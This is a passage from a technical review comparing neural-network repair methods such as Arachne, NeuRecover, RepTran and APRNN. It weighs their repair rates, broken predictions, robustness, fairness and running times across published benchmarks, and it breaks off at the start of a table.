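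SpecRepair also repaired 28 of 36 ACAS Xu cases. The repaired networks gave the same advice as the originals on a median of 99.5% of sampled inputs. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, SpecRepair repaired 88 of 100 cases, with a median time of 71 minutes. DL2, a training method that offers no guarantee, produced networks that the verifier confirmed in all 100 CIFAR-10 cases but in only 10 of 100 cases on the digits. A developer can run a verifier on any network the verifier supports, whatever method produced the weights.

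However, SpecRepair's loop might never end. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) proved in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* that such loops terminate for some simpler models and showed that they need not in general. They left the question open for neural networks.

### Cost and network size

A linear program needs a variable for every weight that may change and constraints for every listed input, so the time and memory it needs grow quickly with layer size. Tao and colleagues repaired ResNet152 (60.2 million weights) and VGG19 (143.7 million) on 50 images at a time. APRNN took between 32 and 61 minutes and lost at most 1.33 points of accuracy, while PRDNN ran out of memory. APRNN raised accuracy on foggy images by 19 points for ResNet152 and 23 for VGG19, but the test images were the same 50 photographs with different amounts of fog.

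PRoViT's program is fast because it changes only part of the last layer. When Ishimoto and colleagues applied it to a larger module inside a vision Transformer, it timed out on five of nine benchmarks based on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

The last layer can also have too few weights to satisfy a long list of corrections, as may happen in a text classifier with two labels. *WARP* (2026) addresses this by repairing the second-to-last layer in Transformers that process text. For region guarantees, Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, calculate bounds on the outputs as a function of the new weights. They used the method to make a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT robust to small changes in its inputs.

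*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) still lists limited scalability and considerable overhead among the weaknesses of existing repair techniques. Even VGG19 has only about one-fortieth as many weights as GPT-J.

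## Comparisons by the inventors of weight-editing methods

Most published tests of repair methods come from people who invented one of the methods being tested. The tests below all use image classifiers, from small convolutional networks to a Vision Transformer.

### Training on the same few images

Sohn and colleagues compared Arachne with retraining on the three most frequent confusions in each of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset. They gave both methods the same five misclassified and 200 correctly classified images, and ran each repair 30 times. A run counted as a success if it fixed at least one of the five misclassified images and kept the other 200 correctly classified.

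The ranking depends heavily on that definition. On CIFAR-10's second most frequent error, birds labelled as deer, retraining fixed 75% of the failures on average and Arachne fixed 44%. Yet retraining succeeded in only 20% of runs, against 80% for Arachne, because it broke about 1% of the correct images. If each image had an independent 1% chance of breaking, all 200 would stay correct in $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, of runs. A developer who could accept two new errors in 200 images would probably prefer retraining here. On the second most frequent traffic-sign error, however, retraining fixed 10% of the failures and Arachne fixed 52%.

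Sohn and colleagues also counted changes on 10,000 unseen test images after repairing the most frequent error:

| Dataset and method | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Arachne | 106 | 98 | +8 |
| CIFAR-10, retraining | 549 | 452 | +97 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Arachne | 67 | 89 | −22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, retraining | 141 | 122 | +19 |

Retraining broke far more answers than Arachne on CIFAR-10, but on both datasets it fixed more answers for each one it broke. Arachne's damage was easier to predict, however. When it repaired cats mislabelled as dogs, about half of the answers it broke were for images of dogs. Retraining fixed the answers for 200 cat images, more than twice as many as Arachne, but broke those for 92 dogs, 89 horses and 80 cars.

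Some features of this experiment helped retraining. The networks were undertrained, so almost any further training could improve them, and Sohn and colleagues used test accuracy to decide when to stop. But the retraining baseline used just 205 images, with no augmented data and no replay of the original training set. Sohn and colleagues call it "too simplistic" and explain that Arachne is meant for developers who have no additional data. The experiment therefore doesn't test network-level repair as developers would normally do it.

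They also gave Arachne 20 new failures to repair, one after another, in a fully trained CIFAR-10 network. It fixed 15, but accuracy on 5,000 unseen images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net loss of about 115 correct answers. They did not include a retraining baseline in this test, so it is unclear whether retraining would have done better.

#### Does the fix carry over to other classes?

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, also compared editing with fine-tuning on very few images, but tested whether a repair learned from one class would help with others. Their edit starts from an image and an altered copy, such as a photo of a police van on a road and the same photo with snow in place of the road. The edit is meant to make the network process the snow as if it were road.

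Let $k$ be the activity that enters a chosen layer at one position in the altered image, and $v$ the activity that leaves it at the same position in the original. The edit looks for new weights $W'$ that turn each $k$ into the matching $v$:

$$\min_{\Lambda} \sum \left\lVert v - f(k;\, W') \right\rVert \quad \text{where} \quad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{\top}$$

Here $f$ is the layer's computation, $d$ is the main direction of the activity $k$, and $C$ summarises the layer's activity on ordinary images. Gradient descent finds the list of numbers $\Lambda$. The edit is *rank-one*, meaning that for any incoming activity $a$ it changes the weighted sums by $\Lambda$ times a single number, $d^{\top}C^{-1}a$. The factor $C^{-1}$ keeps that number small for the kinds of activity that ordinary images often produce.

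The two fine-tuning baselines used the altered image and its class label. "Local" fine-tuning changed the same layer as the edit, and "global" fine-tuning changed that layer and all later ones. The global version did not change the earlier layers, so it was not full network-level repair.

With the police-van pair, the edit reduced errors on about 130 real photographs of other vehicles and road objects in snow. Neither kind of fine-tuning helped the network, a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. On 246 ordinary test images that contained snow, the edited network gave three fewer correct answers.

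In a second test, Santurkar and colleagues repaired CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP had labelled household objects as iPods when they had a piece of paper attached with "iPod" written on it. The edit removed all of these errors. Global fine-tuning removed most of them, but the network then tended to associate the word with teapots, the object in the training image, and became worse at recognising real iPods.

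A larger test used style transfer to alter one element of many images, for example by making wheels look wooden. Each method received three or ten pairs of original and altered images from a single class. Santurkar and colleagues used separate images to choose settings for both methods, accepting only those that lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.25%. Both methods corrected errors in the class that supplied the pairs. In other classes, editing often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning usually caused more errors than it fixed. Giving fine-tuning more examples, or allowing it to lose more accuracy, often worsened its results.

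This is good evidence that fine-tuning on one class can teach the network a false association. If every wooden wheel in the training data belongs to a car, the network can reduce its loss by treating wooden wheels as a sign of a car. The edit uses no labels, so it cannot make this mistake.

But the edit also had more information. It used the original image as well as the altered one, and it computed $C$ from the whole test set, without labels. A loss like AugMix's, which rewards a network for treating altered and unaltered images alike, would have let fine-tuning use the pairs too. DeepRepair also makes its training data with style transfer. A developer could use it to alter training images from every class, which would remove the misleading link between wooden wheels and cars. The experiment shows that editing works better when there are only a few examples from one class, but not how it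 compares with fine-tuning on a well-chosen augmented dataset.

### Retraining with the original training data

Tokui and colleagues gave their retraining baseline far more data when they tested NeuRecover. They set aside a fifth of each original training set for repair and retrained on the other four fifths, plus the misclassified images and a sample of correctly classified ones from the repair set. The retraining still used no altered or generated images.

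Retraining repaired more errors and reached higher accuracy than NeuRecover in all nine combinations of three convolutional networks and three datasets. NeuRecover raised accuracy in only two cases, but it broke fewer correct answers than retraining in six. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, NeuRecover fixed about 320 of 1,912 wrong answers and broke about 330 of 8,088 correct ones, while retraining fixed about 690 and broke about 410.

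NeuRecover's inventors see its main use in repairing one specific type of error. They tested this on six combinations, targeting cats labelled as dogs in CIFAR-10 and shirts labelled as T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST. The averages are:

| Method | Repair rate on the targeted label | Break rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 5.9% | 0.9% | −0.04 points |
| Arachne | 36.5% | 8.9% | −3.6 points |
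| Retraining | 18.3% | 5.7% | +0.1 points |

NeuRecover broke few correct answers, but it also repaired few errors. With VGG16 on Fashion-MNIST, it fixed about 5 of 243 errors on the targeted label and broke about 25 correct answers. Retraining fixed about 37 and broke about 256.

Tokui and colleagues describe retraining as having a "shuffling effect", with many improvements and many new errors, even within one class. Some of this shuffling may have occurred because they seem to have trained a new network from scratch, as they say that retraining began from the "initial state". Yan and colleagues' comparison of two ResNet-152 copies showed that different starting weights alone can change many answers. Fine-tuning the existing weights would probably have caused less shuffling, but Tokui and colleagues did not test this in the experiment.

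Tokui and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of NeuRecover to see which ones limited breakage. The full method had an average break rate of 3.8%. Removing the rule that protects weights behind recent improvements raised it to 5.4%, and replacing NeuRecover's fitness function with Arachne's raised it to 15.6%. The fitness function, which scores candidate patches, therefore limited breakage much more than this use of the training history did, although the history is the method's main idea. NeuRecover's fitness function also made repairs less effective, with an average repair rate of 11.1%, compared with 23.6% for Arachne's.

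Some of the same researchers later tried to avoid breakage altogether. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues tested 66 settings of a simplified NeuRecover on a classifier of car images. When they required that the repair break nothing in either the training or the test data, it fixed very few errors, sometimes one or none.

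#### Changing one neuron, one layer, one block or everything

Qi and colleagues, who developed ArchRepair, ran a more controlled test of how many weights a repair should change. They used 100 failing test images to find the neuron, layer or block with the largest gradients. They then trained only that part on the ordinary training set for 100 epochs, and compared the result with training the whole network in the same way. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

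| Weights open to change | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.00% | 85.17% | 85.31% |
| One neuron | 85.18% | 85.23% | 85.39% |
| One layer | 85.16% | 85.24% | 85.41% |
| One block | 85.19% | 85.24% | 85.47% |
| All | 85.73% | 84.80% | 87.43% |

On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, training one neuron of ResNet-101 gained a net eight correct answers. Training the whole network gained 212 on ResNet-101 but lost 37 on ResNet-50. Differences of a few images could easily be due to chance. On Tiny-ImageNet, training the whole network gave the best result for all three networks, with gains of 0.15 to 0.41 points, while training one neuron changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

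Training one neuron of ResNet-101 took 6,853 seconds, compared with 9,889 for training the whole network. The saving was limited because the network still has to process every training image, however few weights can change.

All four versions used gradient descent on the same data, so this experiment isolates the effect of the number of weights changed better than most. But it hardly tests repair, because the failing images only guided the choice of weights and none of the training data resembled them. The networks also had considerable room to improve and may only have needed more training, since the ResNet-18 that Sinitsin and colleagues used was about 94% accurate on CIFAR-10.

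#### Arachne and DeepRepair in the same test

Qi and colleagues also compared ArchRepair with six existing methods, including DeepRepair, which fine-tunes on augmented data. All methods received 1,000 failing test images and the full training set. Averaged over four networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.0% before repair, 88.5% after Arachne, 88.5% after DeepRepair and 89.9% after ArchRepair. On Tiny-ImageNet the figures were 46.6%, 47.0%, 47.1% and 47.2%. Arachne, which edits a few weights, did about as well as DeepRepair on both datasets.

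However, these scores do not match the description of the test. Qi and colleagues say they excluded the 1,000 failing images when they measured accuracy. The original ResNet-18 classified 8,500 of 10,000 images correctly, so without those failures it would score 8,500 out of 9,000, or 94.4%. They report 85.00% before repair and 88.29% after ArchRepair. If the test did include the 1,000 failures, a method could gain up to ten points by memorising them. The near tie is therefore weak evidence, though it comes from the only one of these studies that compares weight editing with fine-tuning on augmented data.

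### RepTran: a large repair rate and its costs

RepTran, which Ishimoto and colleagues introduced in July 2026, adapts Arachne's approach to Transformers. It repairs the feed-forward module in the last of the network's 12 blocks. This module consists of two layers of weights with 3,072 neurons between them, and RepTran begins by scoring those neurons:

$$\text{score}_i = V_i \times M_i, \qquad V_i = \left|\, \sum_j \left|c_{ij}^{\text{right}}\right| - \sum_j \left|c_{ij}^{\text{wrong}}\right| \,\right|$$

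$M_i$ is the average activation of neuron $i$ on the failing images. The covariance $c_{ij}$ measures how neurons $i$ and $j$ vary together, and RepTran computes it separately for correctly and wrongly classified images. RepTran then rescales $V$ and $M$ to between 0 and 1 and multiplies them. A neuron therefore scores highly if it is strongly active on the failing images and its activity varies differently on those images than on correctly classified ones.

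Each weight in the module connects to one of these neurons. RepTran multiplies the weight's forward impact and gradient loss, the two measures Arachne uses, by the neuron's score and averages the results. It selects the 472 highest-ranking weights, about 0.01% of the module, and uses differential evolution to search for new values for them.

The network was 91.2% accurate on CIFAR-100 and 86.3% accurate on Tiny-ImageNet. For each dataset, Ishimoto and colleagues chose the three worst examples of each of three fault types: confusions between two labels, wrong uses of one label, and failures to recognise one label. This gave 18 benchmarks. The averages on unseen images, over five runs of each, were:

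| Method | Weights changed | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Random choice | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Arachne | 11 on average | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random choice | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The gap between RepTran and the random choice of 472 weights is strong evidence that RepTran's scores identify influential weights. But changing influential weights can break correct predictions as well as fix wrong ones, and RepTran had the highest break rate on every benchmark.

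In its best case, RepTran fixed 20 of 21 targeted errors and broke about 82 of 9,118 correct answers; the net effect on accuracy is unknown. Its most damaging repair fixed about 12 of 13 targeted errors and broke about 490 of 8,634 correct answers, so accuracy fell unless the repair also corrected roughly 480 of the other 1,353 errors. Averaged over all benchmarks, RepTran fixed about 15 targeted errors and broke about 134 correct answers, or roughly nine broken for each error fixed. Arachne's averages were about 3 fixed and 13 broken, or roughly four broken for each error fixed.

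Ishimoto and colleagues combined the two rates by taking the harmonic mean of the repair rate and one minus the break rate. This gives the two percentages similar weight, although correct answers outnumber targeted errors by hundreds to one. The repair that broke about 490 answers scores 0.93 out of 1.

#### How much depends on choosing the right weights

RepTran changed over 40 times as many weights as Arachne, so Ishimoto and colleagues built a version of Arachne that could change the same number. With 11 weights each, RepTran's combined score on CIFAR-100 was 0.49 and the Arachne version's was 0.26. With 472 weights, the scores were 0.914 and 0.908. With 944, the Arachne version was slightly ahead. The results on Tiny-ImageNet followed the same pattern. Most of RepTran's lead over the original Arachne therefore came from changing more weights rather than from the new neuron score.

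The two methods achieved these similar results with largely different weights. Ishimoto and colleagues divided the number of weights that both methods selected by the number that either selected, and the median was 0.13. Two sets of 472 weights with this overlap would share about 109. That is far more than expected by chance, which is unsurprising because both methods use Arachne's measures. But if different sets of weights can repair the same fault about equally well, a successful repair does not prove that the method found the weights that caused the fault.

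#### RepTran against fine-tuning

PRoViT's fine-tuning variant, applied to the same module, did better against RepTran than the averages suggest. It repaired more unseen errors on 15 of the 18 benchmarks, broke fewer correct answers on 10, and did both on eight. It also took 84% less time on average, which Ishimoto and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They emphasise its 20% higher average break rate, but the difference came mostly from a few bad cases, which a developer could have rejected by testing each repair before using it.

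The variant that combined fine-tuning with a linear program repaired 5% more errors than RepTran and broke fewer correct answers, but it took 51% longer. RepTran averaged about eight minutes, so many developers would accept the delay. Ishimoto and colleagues conclude that no variant beat RepTran on repair, breakage and time at once. This is true, but for the combined variant it depends on counting a few minutes of computing time as much as broken answers.

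They also report that, summed over the benchmarks, this variant broke 525 images that neither RepTran nor the Arachne version broke, compared with 137 that only RepTran broke. But they counted an image only if a method broke it in all five runs. RepTran's search is random, so it probably breaks different images each time, and most of these would not count. More of a consistent method's broken images are counted, which helps explain how the variant could look worse here despite its lower break rate.

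Both variants changed one module and used small repair sets without augmented data, so the results provide little evidence about fine-tuning the whole network on a larger dataset. They show that gradient descent can be competitive with search even when both have very little data.

### The same method in different hands

Arachne appears in several of these studies, and its results vary with who tests it and how. In *Arachne: Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the journal version of its paper, Arachne corrected 61.3% of unseen errors on average, compared with 10.2% for a competing repair method. In Ishimoto and colleagues' experiment, it corrected 17.1%. In Sohn and colleagues' early tests, it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than a fraction of a percentage point, but in Tokui and colleagues' tests, it turned up to 39.7% of correct answers into wrong ones.

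These results do not contradict each other, because the test conditions were very different. Ishimoto and colleagues applied Arachne to a Transformer, for which it was not designed. Tokui and colleagues had to write their own version because the original code was unavailable, and they used it to repair many kinds of error at once. Arachne's fitness function depends on the number of failing and correct images, so a balance that works for five failures may not work for hundreds. A competing method can easily look weak in such a test even when researchers apply it in good faith. The same is true of fine-tuning, whose results depend on the learning rate, the stopping point and, above all, the data.

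Small test sets, such as those of Ishimoto and colleagues, also add uncertainty. If a repair fixes seven of eight targeted errors, a 95% confidence interval for its true repair rate runs from about 47% to nearly 100%. Repeating the repair five times shows how much the search varies but adds no test images.

The most reliable findings come from experiments that changed only one part of a method, such as the choice of weights in RepTran or the fitness function in NeuRecover. They show that editing a small set of well-chosen weights can correct a specific error, and that the fitness function strongly affects how much else the repair breaks. They cannot show whether weight editing is better than fine-tuning on a good augmented dataset, because only Qi and colleagues' test included such a dataset.

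## An independent comparison of sixteen repair methods

You et al. ran sixteen repair methods on the same five networks, using the same data splits. Practitioners had told interviewers they distrusted published results because each came from a different set-up. The study is nearly independent, though one of its six authors, Jianjun Zhao, also co-wrote the papers that introduced DeepRepair and FSGMix. The other fourteen methods came from other groups.

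The six network-level methods were Apricot, Editable Training, FSGMix, DeepRepair, HUDD and HybridRepair. The two layer-level methods were REASSURE and 3M-DNN, which cuts a network into sub-networks and uses a verifier to search for the smallest change to each. The eight neuron-level methods were Arachne, CARE, NeuRecover, I-REPAIR, INNER, GenMuNN, DISTRREP and VERE. DISTRREP repairs each kind of misclassification separately and merges the patches, giving priority to the riskiest kinds. VERE uses formal verification to estimate how much repairing each neuron could help.

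You and colleagues collected 36 methods but dropped one for its age and 19 because they could not reproduce them or adapt them to the study. A developer who picks a published repair method therefore has a fair chance of not getting it to work.

### How the study tested them

| Dataset | Network | Layers | Classes | Accuracy before repair | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | LeNet5 | 8 | 10 | 97.90% | 5,000 |
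| UTKFace (faces) | FaceNet | 11 | 2 | 90.33% | 1,976 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 42 | 10 | 86.22% | 5,000 |
| CIFAR10S | ResNet18 | 69 | 10 | 65.54% | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 249 | 1,000 | 71.70% | 25,000 |

CIFAR10S, a variant of CIFAR-10 used to study bias, mixes colour and grey images. For each dataset, You and colleagues split the usual test images in half, making one half available for repair and computing the final scores on the other. They used a separate validation set to choose which repaired version to keep, and ran each method three times on each dataset.

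This design removes the leaks that weakened several of the inventors' tests. A smaller problem remains on ImageNet, where You and colleagues downloaded a trained network and used 50,000 of the training images for validation. The network had probably already learned from those images, so its performance on them was a poor guide to its performance on new ones. This problem did not affect the test images.

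Two other choices probably favoured network-level repair. The repair rate covered every error the network made on the test images, whereas Arachne was designed to fix one type of confusion at a time. You and colleagues used the default settings from the original papers where they could, but they adapted methods to new datasets when necessary, for example by searching over settings for methods that retrain. Retraining methods may therefore have received more tuning than the others.

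### The family averages

Sixteen methods on five datasets would make 80 combinations, of which 63 produced a usable result.

| | Network-level | Layer-level | Neuron-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable results | 25 of 30 | 6 of 10 | 32 of 40 |
| Relative change in accuracy | +0.17% | −0.50% | −1.01% |
| Repair rate | 14.82% | 5.99% | 7.32% |
| Negative flip rate | 1.94% | 0.94% | 1.72% |

Network-level methods repaired about twice as many errors as neuron-level methods but turned slightly more correct answers into wrong ones. Network-level methods took 13 of the 15 top-three places for accuracy, while neuron-level methods took 13 of the 15 bottom-three places. Only 11 of the 63 results had a repair rate above 5% with no loss of accuracy, and ten of those came from network-level methods.

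The repair rates are shares of the errors, although the study's printed formula divides by all test inputs. When the rates are applied to the errors, Arachne, for example, fixed 148 wrong answers on CIFAR10S and broke 163 correct ones. The net loss of 15 correct answers matches the reported fall in accuracy from 65.54% to 65.39%.

The text and the results tables also disagree in places. For example, the individual repair rates for network-level methods average about 19.5%, not 14.82%, which would widen those methods' lead.

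#### How much depends on a few runs

The average accuracy gain of 0.17% for network-level repair depends on one result. HUDD raised accuracy on CIFAR10S by about 5%, which adds 0.2 points to the average, and the other 24 network-level results average roughly zero. HybridRepair, which also selects new images, lost 0.67% on the same network.

The averages also leave out the worst outcomes, because You and colleagues gave no score to runs that lowered accuracy by more than 10%, which they labelled "corrupted". All five corrupted cases came from network-level methods: Editable Training on UTKFace, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Apricot and HybridRepair on ImageNet. If each counted as a 10% loss, the threshold for corruption, the network-level average would fall from +0.17% to about −1.5%, below the neuron-level average.

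Leaving them out is defensible for a developer who tests every repaired network, since a loss that large is easy to notice and the original weights are still available, although the time spent on the repair is lost. FSGMix, DeepRepair and HUDD produced usable networks on all five datasets, so the risk comes from particular methods rather than from training the whole network. You et al. attribute the difference to how drastically a method intervenes. Apricot adjusts all the weights directly and Editable Training changes the training objective, whereas the three dependable methods only alter or add to the training data.

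Neuron-level methods did not ruin any network, but they often could not run. VERE worked only on CIFAR-10, because it requires fully connected layers with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. NeuRecover requires saved earlier copies of the network. None were available for ImageNet, and those for CIFAR10S differed too little for it to locate any faults. DISTRREP needs some classes to matter more than others, so it did not run on MNIST or UTKFace. Arachne, CARE, I-REPAIR, INNER and GenMuNN ran on all five datasets.

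The family averages therefore compare methods on different sets of networks. If a method can run only on easy cases, its average excludes the hard cases that could lower it.

The layer-level column is the least reliable because it rests on four results from 3M-DNN and two from REASSURE, which needs at least three consecutive fully connected layers. You et al. also limited 3M-DNN to repairing one sub-network in each case because its verifier was slow. The comparison did not include PRDNN or APRNN, the best-tested provable methods.

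### Differences within a family

Whether a method is network-level or neuron-level is a poor predictor of its negative flip rate. The rates for the two families differ by 0.22 percentage points, while the differences within each family are many times larger. DeepRepair, which can change every weight, and Arachne, which changes a few, both have a reported average of 0.48%, although Arachne's individual results average 0.61%. Apricot averaged 2.25% and I-REPAIR 4.05%.

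I-REPAIR and INNER account for almost three quarters of the breakage in the neuron-level results. The remaining 22 results average about 0.7%, lower than the layer-level figure. Both methods train their selected weights towards a target, while most of the others search for new values. In the network-level results, Editable Training's run on CIFAR10S accounts for about a quarter of the breakage. It repaired 36.49% of the errors (about 1,257 images) and broke 12.39% of all answers (1,239 images), so about a quarter of the network's answers changed but its accuracy stayed almost the same.

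#### Augmented data against weight search

You et al. used significance tests to sort the methods into groups whose members showed no clear difference. These groups are more informative than the family averages for choosing between weight editing and fine-tuning on augmented data.

Apricot, Editable Training and HUDD had the highest repair rates, and none of them relies on generated images. Apricot learns from submodels, Editable Training rehearses corrections, and HUDD adds new real images. DeepRepair and FSGMix, which fine-tune on altered images, fell into a lower group with three weight searches, Arachne, CARE and NeuRecover. The two augmentation methods did not differ significantly from the weight searches in repair rate. They did not differ significantly in negative flips either, except that NeuRecover did worse.

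The augmentation methods did only slightly better on accuracy. FSGMix was the only network-level method that never reduced accuracy, and its gains ranged from 0.03% to 0.23%. On CIFAR-10, 0.03% is one or two test images. With three repetitions and a handful of datasets, the statistical tests could easily have missed a moderate difference. They therefore don't show that the two approaches are equally good, but they do show that the network-level lead in repair rate comes mostly from methods other than fine-tuning on augmented data.

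This result may be specific to the kind of error in the study. The test images were ordinary, with no added fog, blur or noise. DeepRepair copies the style of the failures, and ordinary misclassified photographs may have no common style to copy. In its inventors' own test, where a known corruption caused the failures, it repaired on average more than half of them for each of the three networks tested.

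#### Does the size of the change explain the damage?

You et al. conclude that methods which modify a network more extensively fix more errors but also break more correct answers. At one extreme, GenMuNN neither fixed nor broke anything on four of the five datasets. Converted to numbers of test images, the CIFAR-10 results show that the network started with 689 errors and 4,311 correct answers.

| Method | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken | Broken per fix |
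|---|---|---|---|
| VERE | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| CARE | 8 | 18 | 2.2 |
| Arachne | 37 | 38 | 1.0 |
| NeuRecover | 47 | 69 | 1.4 |
| INNER | 61 | 68 | 1.1 |
| I-REPAIR | 135 | 368 | 2.7 |
| Apricot | 254 | 269 | 1.1 |

(The figure of 254 for Apricot follows from its accuracy and its negative flip rate.)

Methods that fix more errors also tend to break more correct answers, but the ratio of breaks to fixes varies a good deal. Apricot fixed almost twice as many errors as I-REPAIR and broke about 100 fewer correct answers. CARE changed little, yet it broke two correct answers for each error it fixed. This ratio matters to a developer at least as much as the size of the change, which does not predict it.

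The meaning of "extensive" is also unclear. None of the study's metrics measures how many weights a method changed or by how much, so You and colleagues infer the extent of a modification from how each method works. If "extensive" refers to the number of weights changed, the explanation fails, because DeepRepair can change all of them and breaks far less than I-REPAIR, which changes only a selection. If it refers to how much the network's behaviour changes, the claim is almost true by definition, since fixes and breaks are both changes in behaviour.

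I-REPAIR's poor ratio may have a more specific cause, its limited training data. I-REPAIR is meant for developers who no longer have the original training set, so it trains on a small sample. DeepRepair and FSGMix keep training on images made from the original set, which preserves the old behaviour much as replay does. You et al. attribute I-REPAIR's losses to overfitting. Giving I-REPAIR the full training set would show how much of the damage comes from the missing data, but their experiment did not vary the data separately from the method.

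### Repair on larger networks

Most methods did worse on the larger networks. Arachne repaired 12.7% of the errors on MNIST, 5.4% on CIFAR-10, 4.3% on CIFAR10S and 0.34% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, it fixed about 24 of 7,075 errors and introduced about 28 new ones. CARE repaired 1.16% on CIFAR-10 and 0.11% on CIFAR10S, and it changed practically nothing on ImageNet.

Apricot declined more steeply. On MNIST it repaired almost 74% of the errors and raised accuracy by 1.18%, the best result in the study for a small network. It fixed about 78 of 105 errors and made about 20 correct predictions wrong. Its repair rate fell to 2.62% on CIFAR10S, and on ImageNet it ruined the network. FSGMix, DeepRepair and HUDD repaired more ImageNet errors than Arachne without lowering accuracy. You and colleagues recommend FSGMix and DeepRepair for large models.

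The recommendation is reasonable, but the study cannot show that size causes the decline. It used only one network per dataset, so the largest network also had the most classes and the most varied images. Editing a dozen weights might correct a good share of the errors among ten classes but almost none of those among a thousand, even in networks of the same size. The trend also has exceptions. Editable Training repaired over a third of the errors on CIFAR10S, the second-largest network, and HUDD had its biggest gain there.

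DenseNet121 is also small by current standards, and the study included no Transformer. On a Vision Transformer, Ishimoto and colleagues measured repair rates of 17.1% for Arachne and 74.7% for RepTran. These rates are compatible with the 0.34% because they count only errors of one chosen type at a time. They suggest that a weight edit can still work on a larger network when a developer wants to fix one specific fault, although RepTran also made many correct answers wrong. The benchmark by You and colleagues tested whether weight edits improve the network as a whole, and on ImageNet they did not.

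### Resistance to attack

A repair can preserve a network's accuracy but make it more vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network answer wrongly. You et al. tested for this by measuring the attack success rate, where lower is better.

Apricot cut the attack success rate from about 77% to 23% on MNIST and from about 65% to 21% on CIFAR-10. Editable Training cut it to 16% on MNIST, though its three runs varied widely. HUDD, which was in the top group for both accuracy and repair rate, made networks easier to attack on every dataset. INNER raised the success rate on MNIST from about 81% to 99.7% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 by 11% in relative terms.

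You et al. credit the success of Apricot and Editable Training to their use of the network's internal workings. That cannot be the whole reason, because HUDD uses them too. The gains were also inconsistent. Apricot made the UTKFace and CIFAR10S networks slightly easier to attack, so the study's advice to use it where robustness matters is based on two of the four networks it could repair. The study gives the same advice about Editable Training and mentions autonomous driving as an application, although the method ruined three of the five networks.

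Attack success can also drop sharply without the network becoming more robust. Many attacks follow the network's gradients to find a damaging change to the input, and they fail when those gradients become very small, even if damaging changes still exist. Neither Apricot nor Editable Training was designed to resist attacks, so very small gradients are a possible explanation to rule out before relying on a large drop for either method.

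Small differences in attack success rate mean little. All the methods began with the same CIFAR10S network, but the reported changes imply a starting rate of about 73% for Arachne and 81% for DISTRREP. GenMuNN altered no prediction on the CIFAR10S test set, yet its attack success rate still changed by 2.75%. The printed formula for attack success rate has the same flaw as the one for repair rate, because it divides by all test inputs. That would cap the rate at the network's accuracy, but the neuron-level methods have rates between 81% and 85% on ImageNet, where the network's accuracy is 72%. The study probably divided by the number of correctly classified inputs.

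### Fairness between groups

To measure fairness, You and colleagues compared error rates between groups, defined by race in UTKFace and by colour or grey images in CIFAR10S. Their measure averages the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates, so zero means equal treatment.

On UTKFace the gap was only 0.020 before repair. INNER reduced it by about a third, to 0.013, and Apricot did almost as well. Arachne increased it to 0.0225. These changes are less than one percentage point on fewer than 2,000 images, so the relative figures overstate their importance. The largest deterioration in the study, 44%, came from 3M-DNN.

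The CIFAR10S network was much less fair, with a gap of 0.319. You and colleagues report that every neuron-level method preserved fairness there, but this means that most of the unfairness remained. Arachne, CARE and I-REPAIR changed the gap by less than 1%, and INNER, which reduced it most, brought it down to 0.293. This is unsurprising, because the methods were designed to correct errors in general. The study did not cover FairFLRep and similar methods, which are designed to reduce the gap itself.

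You et al. also advise against DISTRREP in applications like UTKFace. Their results do not support this advice, since DISTRREP never ran on UTKFace and narrowed the gap on CIFAR10S by 2.5%.

### Running time

Weight editing has a reputation for being quick. The measured times, on a machine with two consumer graphics cards, only partly bear this out.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
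| Apricot | 13 h 46 min | 227 h | Network ruined |
| FSGMix | 9 min | 13 min | 25 h 32 min |
| DeepRepair | 1 h 10 min | 4 h 23 min | 35 h 22 min |
| HUDD | 1 min | 6 h 46 min | 12 h 6 min |
| 3M-DNN | 17 s | 49 s | Out of memory |
| Arachne | 1 min | 19 min | 7 h 41 min |
| CARE | 4 min | 20 min | 65 h 6 min |
| I-REPAIR | 17 min | 36 min | 144 h 30 min |
| INNER | 35 s | 13 min | 2 h 9 min |

The layer-level methods were the fastest in the cases where they ran. Neither of the other two families was clearly faster than the other. FSGMix took less time than Arachne on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet I-REPAIR took six days to adjust its selected weights, while FSGMix fine-tuned the whole network in about one day. The slowest run was Editable Training on CIFAR10S, which took 323 hours. GenMuNN ran for 52 hours on the same network without changing any of its predictions.

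Changing fewer weights does not necessarily make a search shorter. RepTran searched over 472 weights and took 476 seconds on average, while Arachne searched over about 11 and took 621. Ishimoto and colleagues found that in 87.8% of runs, RepTran's search reached a good solution early and stopped. The time goes into evaluating candidates on many images, so a search that starts with influential weights can finish sooner even though it has more of them to set.

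### Other benchmarks

*AIREPAIR* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2022), an earlier platform, lets users run several existing repair tools on the same network. Its main test compared Apricot, DeepRepair and DL2 on eight image classifiers. DL2 trains a network to satisfy logical constraints. The table gives accuracy before repair and the change after it in percentage points.

| Dataset and network | Before | Apricot | DeepRepair | DL2 |
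|---|---|---|---|---|
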